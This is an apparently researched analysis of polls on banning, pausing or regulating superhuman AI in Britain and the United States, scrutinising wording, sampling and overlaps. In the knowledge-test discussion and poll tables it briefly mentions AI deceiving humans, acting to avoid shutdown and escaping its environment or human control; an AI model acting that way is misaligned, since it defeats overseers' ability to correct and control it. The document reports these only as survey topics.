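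The surveys also differ on whether prevention is more popular than a pause. In AIPI's polls, 63% wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, but only 49% supported a legally enforced pause. In the AIMS supplement, 69% of all respondents supported the six-month pause. If at least 10% had no opinion on the ban, its support among all respondents was at least 12 points lower. AIPI's pause was stricter than YouGov's, since it had legal force and covered advanced AI research in general. Americans in 2023 seem to have responded more to how much a measure would stop and who would enforce it than to whether it was called a pause or a ban.

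The involvement of a second organisation makes it less likely that AIPI's agenda produced the result. The Sentience Institute is mainly interested in how people treat AI systems, and Pauketat and colleagues worried that attention to AI risk might reduce moral concern for AI. They also registered their plans before collecting the data, and the institute has published the answers, in Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, so outsiders can check for omitted findings. But both organisations used online panels, so careless or dishonest respondents could have affected both results in the same way.

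Even under fairly harsh assumptions, supporters of prevention were the largest group, though well short of a majority. If 20% of AIMS respondents had no opinion and 15% of the rest agreed with every statement whatever it said, about 38% of all adults actually supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI (48% × 0.8). At most 30% opposed it, counting everyone in the middle of the scale as an opponent (37% × 0.8).

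## British polls on a ban, 2023 and 2025

YouGov surveyed the British public for the campaign group ControlAI in October 2023 and January 2025. ControlAI reported 60% support for preventing or banning superhuman AI on two questions from the first survey and one from the second. Each question was about a different measure, so the repeated figure is poor evidence that opinion held steady.

### Three results of 60%

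YouGov conducted the first poll on 18 and 19 October 2023, two weeks before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 60% of voters believed public policy should prevent AI from acquiring superhuman capabilities, not just delay it. The same share supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. The first question was about a policy goal, like AIPI's American question of September 2023, while the second was about a treaty that would depend on other countries.

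For the second poll, YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025, which gives a margin of error of ±2.0 points by the simple formula. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists 60% support for prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. Perrigo's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025), the first news report of the poll, describes the same result as support for outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" models. The two descriptions differ slightly, because AI that could become smarter than humans may not be smarter yet. Under either description, respondents were judging a legal ban, apparently a British one, rather than a treaty or a general policy aim.

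Another pair of results may come from a repeated question. In 2023, 74% agreed that policy should aim to stop AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, and in 2025, 73% favoured halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. ControlAI's summaries only paraphrase the two questions, so the similarity could again be a coincidence.

The summaries also leave out how many people opposed a ban, but answers to other questions in the 2023 poll allow a rough estimate. Slowing the growth of AI capabilities had 57% support and 24% opposition, with 19% on neither side. YouGov also found that 18% didn't know whether companies should have to register large training runs, and 20% didn't know whether policy should regulate the creation of AI models. If about a fifth were also undecided on preventing superhuman AI, then roughly a fifth opposed a ban, and supporters outnumbered opponents by about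 three to one.

More people wanted to prevent superhuman AI (60%) than to slow AI down (57%), although prevention is the more drastic step. The difference is small enough to be chance. Respondents may also have thought that slowing AI down would hold back useful products, while a ban on superhuman AI would take away nothing they already had. The word "rapidly" made a large difference. At least 14% of voters (74 − 60) wanted to stop AI from becoming superhuman quickly but did not say that policy should prevent it altogether. Some of them may have been content for it to happen slowly.

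ControlAI concluded that neither major party would risk alienating "a meaningful portion of its electorate" by adopting AI safety policies. That is an overstatement for slowing AI down, which a quarter of voters opposed. Support for the treaty did cross the Brexit divide, with 60% of people who had voted to remain in the European Union and 69% of those who had voted to leave backing it. If those figures and the overall 60% are all correct, support among everyone else must have been lower. If Remain and Leave voters each made up three-eighths of the sample, a little under half of the remaining quarter supported the treaty. That quarter would include people who were too young to vote in the referendum or did not vote, and they may have been less likely to have an opinion.

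### Why 75% would ban one thing and 60% another

The January 2025 poll included several measures that ControlAI was itself promoting. The table lists the share of UK adults who supported each.

| Measure | Support (%) |
|---|---|
| Make developers prove that systems are safe before release | 87 |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Safety Institute | 82 |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76 |
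| Prohibit AI that can break out of its environment | 75 |
| Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73 |
| A licensing regime | 71 |
| Prohibit AI that can recursively improve itself | 63 |
| Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60 |

Since the same people answered every question, at least 15% of adults supported prohibiting AI that can escape but not AI that is smarter than humans. People who agree with everything do not explain the gap, because they would raise support for both bans equally.

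The most likely explanation is that "breaking out" is by definition a failure, since the system has got away from the people who are supposed to control it, and hardly anyone stands to gain from that. Being smarter than humans is an ability, and people can hope that it will cure diseases or make the country richer. Someone who wants superhuman AI to be built but contained can consistently support a ban on AI that can break out and oppose a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. A system that makes itself more powerful could be both more useful and harder to control, but the 63% for self-improvement is much closer to the figure for smarter-than-human AI.

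ControlAI would probably not accept the distinction. It campaigns on the view that nobody knows how to control superhuman AI, in which case a law against AI that can escape would already ban superhuman AI. Respondents who supported only that law either thought control was possible or had not realized the law would have this effect.

Confusion about the threshold may also have lowered support for the broader ban. In a British poll the previous year, 20% of adults thought that somebody had already developed human-level AI. People who believe that may think a ban on smarter-than-human AI could block the next version of a product they use. A ban on escape wouldn't raise that concern, because people don't buy chatbots for their ability to escape. Estimating how much this mattered would require knowing how many people opposed each ban and how many didn't know, and neither ControlAI nor Perrigo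 gives those figures.

The top of the table shows that 87% of adults wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, while 60% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. At least 27% therefore wanted proof but did not support a ban (87 − 60). At least 47% supported both (87 + 60 − 100), and some of them may have wanted the ban only until developers could supply the proof. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, described such a conditional ban to Perrigo, saying that nobody should try to build superintelligent systems before there is a way to prove them safe. The published results do not separate people who agree with Miotti from people who think nobody should ever build such systems.

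### British polls from other sponsors

YouGov also ran a poll with its own questionnaire, surveying 2,082 adults in Great Britain from 1 to 4 December 2023. It asked how comfortable they were with AI at three levels of intelligence. For AI less intelligent than the average person, 47% were comfortable and 38% uncomfortable. For human-level AI, 37% were comfortable and 50% uncomfortable. For AI more intelligent than the average person, 26% were comfortable and 60% uncomfortable.

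This poll also produced a figure of 60%, and no campaigner chose its wording. But it measured discomfort, which is a much weaker response than support for a ban, and many people are uncomfortable with things they would leave legal. The threshold was also far lower than superhuman AI, because the AI only had to be more intelligent than the average human, as about half of all people are. The poll is better evidence of the direction of opinion, because unease grew with each increase in the AI's intelligence.

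The consultancy Public First asked UK adults more directly whether anyone should build superhuman AI. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the survey, which the firm completed before the prime minister called the 2024 general election. It found that 21% of adults thought trying to create a superintelligence, defined as an AI significantly more intelligent than any human, was a good idea, while 51% thought it was a bad idea and 60% called it dangerous. The report's foreword is by an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, who looks forward to "widespread AI deployment", so the report's backers had no obvious reason to exaggerate opposition.

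The 51% is nine points below ControlAI's figures, but 28% of Public First's respondents chose neither answer. Among those who did choose, 71% thought that creating a superintelligence was a bad idea (51 ÷ 72). In YouGov's December poll, 70% of those who took a side were uncomfortable (60 ÷ 86). Neither poll came from a group campaigning for a ban. Their questions were different enough that the results could easily have differed too, so the closeness is partly luck.

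Dupont and colleagues also found that 40% of adults had not known that leading AI companies aimed to create a superintelligence. Those people were judging a plan they had just heard about, and many of their answers may have been pseudo-opinions. The respondents in ControlAI's polls were probably no better informed. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is science fiction sees nothing to lose in banning it, and might answer differently after learning that large companies are investing in it. Support could rise if people find the news alarming, or fall if they start to think about jobs and growth.

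More respondents expected harms from superintelligence than benefits. Some 70% thought that it would be used to create new weapons, and 38% expected it to try to destroy human civilisation, while 27% thought that it would radically speed up economic growth and 16% that it would end war. Since 51% called building it a bad idea, at least 13% of adults objected to it without expecting it to try to destroy civilisation.

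Of the same respondents, 40% wanted to slow the pace of advanced AI, 35% wanted to keep today's pace and 10% wanted to speed it up. ControlAI found much more support for slowing down, at 57%, and a likely reason is that Public First offered a middle option. Only 17% wanted an immediate ban on all new AI research and 40% thought such a ban was a bad idea, although about half were open to one at some point. It was the only policy in the survey that more people rejected than wanted immediately. People could reject this ban and still oppose superhuman AI, as in Public First's 2023 American poll, and many evidently did.

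In December 2025, YouGov ran a larger survey of 2,911 UK adults for the organisation Diffusion. Diffusion's *UK Compass* combines the survey with five focus groups. The survey oversampled Black British and South-East Asian people and voters in marginal constituencies, and Diffusion weighted the results to match the adult population. *UK Compass* reports a margin of error of ±2.7 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,300 people.

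Most respondents (65%) thought AI was developing too fast, and 2% thought it was developing too slowly. Given a choice, 85% thought Britain needed stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, and 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. That 85% is close to the 87% who wanted proof of safety in ControlAI's January poll. Both figures are about 25 points higher than the majority support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI.

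Diffusion's six policy trade-offs don't show how many people would have chosen stopping, because none of them offered it as an answer. They were about independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright, child safety, digital ID and access to health service data. Diffusion nonetheless interprets the public as not "asking anyone to stop" in its *UK AI Compass*, a page that promotes the report.

### The objection that a ban would be futile

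When the January 2025 results came out, a writer for the technology news site BGR objected in *Brits Want To Ban 'Smarter-Than-Human' AI* that a British ban would achieve nothing. The writer argued that Britain would lose the benefits of superhuman AI and still face its dangers, because "the rest of the world will develop it." They also expected an international agreement to fail, because governments would fund secret projects and independent developers might reach superhuman AI quietly or by accident. As evidence that small developers could do so, the writer cited researchers who had spent less than $50 training a model to rival one of OpenAI's.

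ControlAI answers the first part of the objection by saying that it does not want Britain to act alone. Its 2023 poll already included the treaty question. In September 2026 it published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories wanted "a coalition of the willing" and that 15 of them were former ministers.

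In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain first ban superhuman AI at home and then recruit other states. He argues that they would have a reason to join because a technology nobody can control would threaten every government's sovereignty, including that of the country that built it.

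Browne's argument works only if governments believe that superhuman AI would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it has a strong incentive to build it first. The incentive is almost as strong for a government that only suspects a rival expects to control it. A national ban might make Britain a more credible advocate for a treaty, but it would not remove either incentive.

The reply also doesn't solve the problem of secret development, though BGR's example is weaker evidence of that problem than it looks. The researchers trained the $50 model using existing AI systems, which showed that imitating a capable model is cheap, not that building the first one is. If the first superhuman system needs a very large computing cluster, inspectors could look for the cluster, and 76% of respondents in the January poll supported monitoring such clusters. Cheap imitation is a more serious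 problem after somebody has broken a treaty and built the system, because others could then copy it.

The polls give only indirect evidence about what the public would want if other countries went ahead. Public First came closest to testing this, by making people choose between two priorities. In its poll, 39% thought Britain should stay at the technological frontier and have the world's most powerful systems, while 43% thought it should develop AI responsibly, even if that meant going more slowly and seeing China or another country get ahead. The other 18% didn't know. The question was about AI in general, and neither option was a ban. Even so, the cautious option led by only four points when it came with these drawbacks, and the disagreement cut across demographic groups and political parties. Support for a ban that bound only Britain could well be below 60%.

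People may also doubt that the state could enforce a ban. In Diffusion's survey, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, including 48% who had no trust in it at all. The 60% can still be sincere, since a person can think something should be illegal and expect the law to fail.

The proposal reached Parliament on 8 September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superhuman AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons says in a news report, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, that ControlAI drafted the bill and that bills of this type very rarely become law. The government told reporters that the bill was not the right approach.

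Lawmakers who want to know what the public thinks of the bill have little recent evidence, because the January 2025 poll is apparently still the latest in Britain to ask about banning smarter-than-human AI. A petition on Parliament's website, Woolley's *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, hints at how strongly people feel. It asked the government to negotiate a worldwide ban, and at one count, while still open, it had 63 of the 10,000 signatures that would oblige ministers to respond. Petitions need publicity, and most people had surely never heard of this one. But 60% of British adults is more than 30 million people, and almost none of them had looked for a way to ask for a ban.

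## The Future of Life Institute survey of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's American survey offered separate answers for people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and people who wanted nobody to build it at all, a distinction ControlAI's British polls could not make. Of 2,000 adults, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% thought developers should go ahead only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. The institute added the two for its headline figure of 64%. It published the survey on 19 October 2025 and used the results three days later to launch its statement calling for a prohibition.

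### What respondents read first

Bryson Gillette, a campaign and public affairs firm, ran the survey. Its founder, Bill Burton, was Barack Obama's spokesman in Obama's first presidential campaign. The firm reached people by text message and through a panel, and they answered online between 29 September and 5 October. It says it weighted the sample to "accurately represent the national population". Langer quotes AAPOR's advice to avoid claiming that volunteer panels are representative. Among the respondents, 46% used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had barely or never used them.

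Respondents read short descriptions of expert-level AI and superhuman AI. They read that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on expert-level AI, and that Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build superhuman AI. Each description ended with one sentence giving the case for the technology and one giving the case against. For superhuman AI, proponents argued that it would bring "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". Respondents then rated seven possible benefits and six possible risks as reasons for or against developing expert-level AI, and six of each for superhuman AI.

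The introduction was reasonably balanced, especially for a poll with a campaigning sponsor. The benefits, which included an end to disease, ageing and death, were as dramatic as the risks, which included human extinction. Majorities rated every benefit as a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so the text did not simply frighten people into rejecting the idea.

The most one-sided passage was the claim that many AI researchers believed superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Many researchers held that view, but the passage omitted that others disagreed. The claim may have made superhuman AI seem closer and harder to control, though it does not appear to have persuaded many people. According to Bryson Gillette, few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

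In response to another question, half of the respondents said advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". The wording almost implies that answer, because safeguards are proper only if they prevent significant harm. If this question came before the one about whether to develop superhuman AI, it could have made people answer that one more cautiously.

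Respondents read little about the drawbacks of restraint. The descriptions listed competition with other countries among the benefits, but did not mention that a ban might be hard to enforce or might delay useful products. The briefing probably left fewer people guessing what superhuman AI meant, but the results show what Americans think after a few minutes of instruction, which may differ from what they think without it.

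### Never, or only once it is safe

The table shows how respondents thought each technology should be developed. Bryson Gillette reports totals for people who were "bought in", meaning they chose one of the two most permissive answers. Subtracting the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" gives the share who chose normal business processes. The last row is the remainder, presumably people who were not sure.

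| Answer | Expert-level AI (%) | Superhuman AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 30 |
| Only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 40 | 34 |
| An answer the firm classed as "ambiguous" | 22 | 16 |
| Through normal business processes | 12 | 11 |
| As quickly as possible | 5 | 5 |
| Remainder | 4 | 4 |

The firm's executive summary misstates the share of people who were bought in for expert-level AI as just under one in ten. The detailed results give 17%. They also give two figures, 56% and 57%, for the share opposed to developing expert-level AI on current terms, probably because of rounding.

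Opposition was only seven points higher for superhuman AI than for expert-level AI, but it was much firmer. The share who said "never" was 13 points higher, while the share who wanted confirmation of safety was six points lower. Enthusiasm was about the same for both. Most people who answered differently about the two technologies must therefore have already had doubts about expert-level AI, or at least no clear view in its favour.

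Of those who opposed superhuman AI on current terms, 18% were ambiguous or in favour when asked about expert-level AI. They make up about 12% of all adults (0.18 × 64), which leaves at most 52% who opposed both. Since 56% or 57% opposed expert-level AI, 4% or 5% of adults must have opposed it without also opposing superhuman AI. It is hard to think of a good reason to object only to the weaker technology, so many of those answers were probably careless.

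The 34% who wanted safety confirmed first can count towards either side. Campaigners can add them to the 30% who said "never" and correctly report that 64% oppose building superhuman AI today. AI companies can add them to the 16% who supported building it and report, also correctly, that 50% would accept superhuman AI on some terms, compared with 30% who would not accept it on any.

News coverage did not distinguish between the two groups. Nolan (2025) reported in the *Fortune* article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* that 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until it was "provably safe and controllable". Almost half of that 64% had said "never" (30 ÷ 64 = 47%), so proof would not satisfy them. Hardin makes a similar mistake in the institute's announcement and also writes that people wanted "scientific agreement" on safety.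 That phrase makes the result sound closer to the statement's demand for a broad scientific consensus, but the answer, as Bryson Gillette describes it, refers only to confirming that the technology can be controlled and made safe.

For this group, it matters who would do the confirming. When the firm asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organisations and national regulators were the most popular choices, followed by independent scientific organisations and then technology companies. Yet one in five adults said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, and this answer was most common among opponents of superhuman AI. If some of those people also chose the conditional answer, they asked for an assurance that they might not believe from anyone, so their position may be close to "never" in practice.

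None of the answers mentioned a law. A person can think that nobody should ever build superhuman AI and still doubt that the government should or could forbid it. The 30% therefore measures how many people reject the technology outright, and support for an unconditional legal ban could be lower.

### Support for a pause and for heavy regulation

Respondents also rated several approaches to developing advanced AI, on a scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. Opposition to superhuman AI was also 64%, but on a different question. As few as 28% of adults could have given both answers (64 + 64 − 100), although the real overlap was surely much larger.

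"Slow, heavily regulated" development was more popular, at 73%. The Future of Life Institute reports that a similar share supported regulation "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before deployment, and that 12% opposed strong regulation.

Respondents could support as many approaches as they liked. Since 64% supported the pause and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, at least 37% supported both. The two are compatible if one follows the other. It is harder to see how heavy regulation fits with the approach that Bryson Gillette labels "regulation like software", because most software in the United States goes on sale without a regulator's approval. That approach was the third most popular, ahead of the pause, so at least 64% supported it and at least 37% supported both it and heavy regulation. It was the favourite of men, technology workers and people who used AI every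 day.

Some of them may have taken "regulation like software" to mean something strict, while others probably thought any regulation was better than none. The percentages show which approaches people found acceptable, but someone who accepted both a pause and heavy regulation may strongly prefer one of them. The pause was among the three most popular approaches for women, people without degrees and people with household incomes below $50,000, but not for men, graduates or people with higher incomes.

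### The claim that 95% do not want a race

Max Tegmark, the institute's president and an AI researcher at MIT, said in the announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Nolan repeated the claim in *Fortune* the same day. The 95% is everyone except the 5% who wanted developers to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible. It includes the 64% who opposed building it on current terms, but also the 16% who gave an ambiguous answer, the 11% who favoured normal business processes and the remaining 4%.

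The 11% who want companies to carry on as normal are the least convincing opponents of a race. The Future of Life Institute describes the leading AI companies as "racing" towards human-level systems and beyond. If so, these respondents are accepting a race. Bryson Gillette grouped them with the 5%, as people content with continued development "under current conditions".

Tegmark's own definition of a race also counts against his 95% figure. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he describes two camps. One camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first. The other rejects the race and tends to support binding safety standards, with no superintelligence until developers can meet them. The 64% fit well in the second camp. But someone who wants American companies to build it first, by ordinary commercial means, belongs in the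 first camp and still counts towards the 95%. Many respondents had some sympathy with that aim, since 59% rated competing with other countries as a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

The small number of people who chose speed also reflects the choices offered. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a December 2025 Fox News poll that gave registered voters only two options. Eight in ten favoured a careful approach to AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. That is four times the institute's 5%. The two results do not contradict each other, because the Fox question was about AI in general and gave people a reason to hurry. But they show that 5% is not a reliable estimate of how many Americans would support an AI race if it were described to them as one.

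Hardin instead describes the same 5% as the share who support the "current status quo of unregulated development". But the answer was about speed and did not mention regulation. The closest match to the status quo is everyone who was bought in, which is 16% for superhuman AI and 17% for expert-level AI. With those figures, the institute could still have said that opponents of superhuman AI on current terms outnumbered supporters four to one.

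### Why far more people supported unrestricted development

When respondents rated different approaches, support for unrestricted development was much higher than 5% in some groups. It was 52% among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning, 46% among those who described their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, and 39% each among technology workers, daily users of AI and people who scored poorly on the firm's test of AI knowledge. These were the most supportive groups, so support among all adults was lower.

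The low scorers made up 15% of the sample, so the 39% of them who supported unrestricted development were almost 6% of all adults (0.39 × 15). That is more than the 5% of all adults who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and any supporters in the other 85% of the sample would widen the gap.

Some of the difference comes from what the two questions covered. "Unrestricted" means without rules, and a person can oppose rules without wanting anyone to hurry. The ratings were also for advanced AI, which included expert-level systems. A fairer comparison is with everyone who was bought in. Among low scorers, that was 21% for expert-level AI and 23% for superhuman AI, which are still 18 and 16 points below 39%.

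The format probably explains much of the rest. On the question about superhuman AI, people had to pick one answer, so choosing speed meant rejecting every more cautious option. When rating approaches, they could somewhat support unrestricted development and also support its opposite. Among workers in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. Heavily regulated development had the most support in that group, so at least 52% supported it too, and at least 4% must have supported both. Low scorers also liked heavy regulation best, with an immediate pause second.

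Bogus respondents could also have had a large effect on these ratings. Pew Research Center warned in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020), a study of more than 60,000 interviews, that such respondents can inflate approval ratings. They would also tend to be among the low scorers, because people who answer a knowledge test without reading it usually do badly.

The make-up of the low-scoring group fits this explanation. It was younger than the other groups, with 36% aged 18 to 34, and 23% of its members were Hispanic. Mercer notes that bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, possibly because researchers are keen to recruit both groups. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* describes an experiment in which 24% of opt-in respondents who claimed to be Hispanic said they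 were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. However, plenty of real people are young or Hispanic and know little about AI, so the group's make-up is only weak evidence.

A rough calculation shows how few careless respondents it would take. Suppose that a share b of the low scorers approved of everything, and that 23% of the others supported unrestricted development, the same as the share who were bought in on superhuman AI. Then

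39% = b + 23% × (1 − b)

This gives b = 21%, so about a fifth of the low scorers, or 3% of the whole sample, would be enough to produce the gap. Bryson Gillette's sample was recruited partly by text message and may have had fewer unreliable respondents than the opt-in sample Pew tested, in which 7% said yes to most questions, but 3% is quite plausible.

The same problem may affect the figure for AI workers. Few Americans work in AI or machine learning, so a handful of false claims can distort the group's results. Many real AI workers may well dislike restrictions, but a survey in which anyone can claim the job doesn't reliably measure their views.

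The 5% figure is not necessarily more accurate than the 39% figure. Some people probably did like the idea of unrestricted development but chose a more cautious answer when they could give only one. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports on a later poll that avoided such double answers by showing 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements.

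### Knowledge of AI and opposition to it

The firm measured knowledge by listing 16 abilities and asking whether AI already had each one, would gain it within some number of years, or would never gain it. High scorers, who got at least 12 right, made up 24% of the sample. Moderate scorers (8 to 11 right) made up 61%, and low scorers (7 or fewer) made up 15%.

| View of superhuman AI | High (%) | Moderate (%) | Low (%) |
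|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or only once safe | 72 | 64 | 49 |
| Ambiguous | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Bought in | 13 | 15 | 23 |

The 23-point difference between high and low scorers is not due to chance. The groups had about 480 and 300 members, so the simple formula gives a margin of error of 7.2 points on the difference, and weighting would not widen it enough to matter. Low scorers were also more often unsure, but among those who took one of the three positions, 73% of high scorers and 53% of low scorers were opposed, which is still a 20-point gap.

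The Future of Life Institute takes the pattern as evidence that people with more knowledge of AI "demand tighter safeguards". That would be useful to campaigners, because it would mean that opposition does not come from ignorance. But the test may partly have measured concern about AI as well as knowledge of it.

Two of the 16 abilities were deceiving humans and taking action to avoid being shut down. Respondents earned a point for each one they said AI already had. Just under half were right about deception, and fewer were right about shutdown. Someone who knew nothing about the research would probably get both right if they distrusted AI and both wrong if they liked it. The answer on shutdown was also debatable in 2025, when most of the evidence came from laboratory tests rather than products people used.

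Suspicion could have added at most two points out of 16, so it could only have moved people who were near a boundary between groups. Someone with 10 of the other 14 answers right would be a moderate scorer without the two points and a high scorer with them. But most respondents knew that AI could translate text and recommend films, so easy questions like those did little to separate high scorers from moderate ones. Harder questions did more to separate them, and these two were among the hardest. Recalculating the groups without these two questions would show how much of the pattern depends on concern.

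Concern about the risks does not by itself explain the high scores. High scorers were more worried than other respondents about the risks, but they were also more enthusiastic about several benefits. For example, 91% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. Low scorers gave weaker ratings to both benefits and risks, which would be consistent with being uninterested or not reading the questions.

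Careless answers could explain part of the difference but not most of it. If the same fifth of low scorers had picked at random from six answers, including "not sure", a third of them would have chosen one of the two opposed answers. Opposition among the other low scorers would then have been 53%, still well below the 64% among moderate scorers.

Age may also have contributed to the link. Of the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older, and opponents of superhuman AI were also older than average. Sex would have weakened the link, because high scorers were slightly more likely to be men and opponents were more likely to be women. The published figures do not adjust for age or sex, so it is unclear how much of the link would remain among people of the same age and sex.

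The pattern reverses when respondents rate their own knowledge. People who called it advanced or expert were more likely to favour development, and made up 36% of those who were bought in on superhuman AI. Opponents were more likely than average to say they had only basic knowledge or none. Bryson Gillette acknowledges that frequent users, self-described experts and people in the technology industry tended to share the views of low scorers. Many of these people may overrate themselves, or using AI and knowing about its dangers may affect opinion differently, or both.

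Outside research offers some support for the firm's result. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in six studies and a comparison across countries that people who understood less about AI were typically more receptive to it, because they were more likely to see it as magical. Differences in how much people feared AI's effect on humanity did not explain the link, which suggests that knowledge and caution can be related even when the knowledge test does not give higher scores to people who fear AI. But Tully and colleagues studied consumers, and people who are reluctant to use a product may not want to ban it.

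Findings in the wider literature are more mixed. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites research in which people with more computer literacy were more likely to see algorithms as fair, but also work linking literacy to a greater sense of risk, because people who know more are more aware of how companies use their personal data. The safest conclusion from the institute's survey is that opposition to superhuman AI was not confined to people who knew little about AI. The survey cannot show whether learning more would turn a supporter into an opponent, because it compared different people at one time.

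### Expecting superhuman AI anyway

Most respondents (67%) expected somebody to build superhuman AI whatever the public wanted, while 23% expected something to prevent it and 11% were not sure. For expert-level AI, 75% expected somebody to build it and 15% expected something to prevent it. About half of adults thought superhuman AI would arrive within five years, and the most common expectation was that it would come with minimal safeguards.

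At least 31% of adults therefore both opposed superhuman AI on current terms and expected it to be developed (64 + 67 − 100). This combination was most common among high scorers, 77% of whom expected superhuman AI, so at least 49% of them held both views. Low scorers were less opposed, and fewer of them (54%) expected it. Respondents were evidently not rejecting superhuman AI because they thought of it as science fiction, at least after reading that large companies planned to build it.

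The 23% who expected prevention included both people who thought technical limits would stop superhuman AI and people who thought governments would. The share who expected a government ban must therefore have been lower than 23%, and far below the 64% who did not want developers to go ahead on current terms.

This pessimism may have affected the answers about what should happen. A person who wants nobody ever to build superhuman AI, but is sure somebody will build it, might choose confirmation of safety as the best realistic outcome. If many people reasoned that way, more than 30% of Americans would prefer a world without superhuman AI.

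## A ban set against other policies: the AI Policy Institute survey of June 2026

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and an alternative. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% of the same sample did. The Future of Life Institute asked Americans how developers should build superhuman AI, but it did not make them choose between a ban and another kind of law.

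### The survey and its three pairings

The institute ran the survey online on 10 and 11 June with members of opt-in panels, and posed most of its policy questions as forced choices. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show that all 1,007 people answered all three pairings of a ban, standards and no regulation, although the institute's report mentions split-sample experiments, in which random groups get different wording. Changes in the ban's support between pairings therefore cannot come from changes in who answered.

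The sample needed a lot of correction. About 18% of respondents had not voted in 2024 or were not sure whether they had, and the institute weighted them down to 5%, so each counts as a little over a quarter of a person. The 55 Hispanic respondents make up 11% of the weighted sample, so each counts as about two people. The institute says YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers, but gives no figures for the comparison in its report.

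The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of the three options. Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than existing ones, until more research had proved that such systems would be safe. Under "regulatory guardrails", which the institute's report calls mandatory standards, companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. Those models would need guardrails against extreme risks, including some to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI "from evading human control".

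| Pairing | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Standards or a ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 19 |

This conditional ban would stop a slightly better chatbot as well as superhuman AI, so someone who wants a law only against superhuman AI has good reason to choose standards instead. The 21% is therefore not an estimate of support for banning superhuman AI.

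The threshold, systems "currently in existence", was also unclear. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to a vetted group of organisations. Most respondents had never used it and may have been thinking of weaker public products.

### How the rival changes support for the ban

Support for the ban fell 42 points, from 63% to 21%, when the alternative changed from no regulation to standards, although the description of the ban was almost identical. Some of those voters may have switched to "not sure", which 13% chose when the ban was paired with standards. At least 29% of voters (42 − 13) therefore chose the ban over no regulation and then chose standards over the ban.

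Those two answers are consistent with ranking standards first, a ban second and no regulation last, which is how the sample as a whole ranked them. At least 44% of voters chose standards both times (78 + 66 − 100). If people answered consistently, at most 21% ranked the ban first and at most 8% ranked no regulation first.

A question listing all three options might give different figures, because some people tend to choose the middle option. The institute's press release *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* covers an early June 2024 poll with a longer list of four approaches, ranging from a pause to free development. It reports 80% for safety mandates and 24% for self-regulation. These add up to more than 100%, so people must have been able to favour more than one approach. The release gives no figure for the pause.

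A list of options from July 2024 is easier to interpret. Robertson (2024), in the POLITICO newsletter *What voters want on AI from Trump*, reports that 29% of nearly 1,000 respondents wanted regulation "as strict as possible". Another 38% chose a middle course of removing barriers but adding safety rules, 4% wanted to remove all regulations, and 29% were not sure. The strictest option lost there too, but by much less than the ban lost to standards in 2026, perhaps because strict regulation sounds less drastic than a ban.

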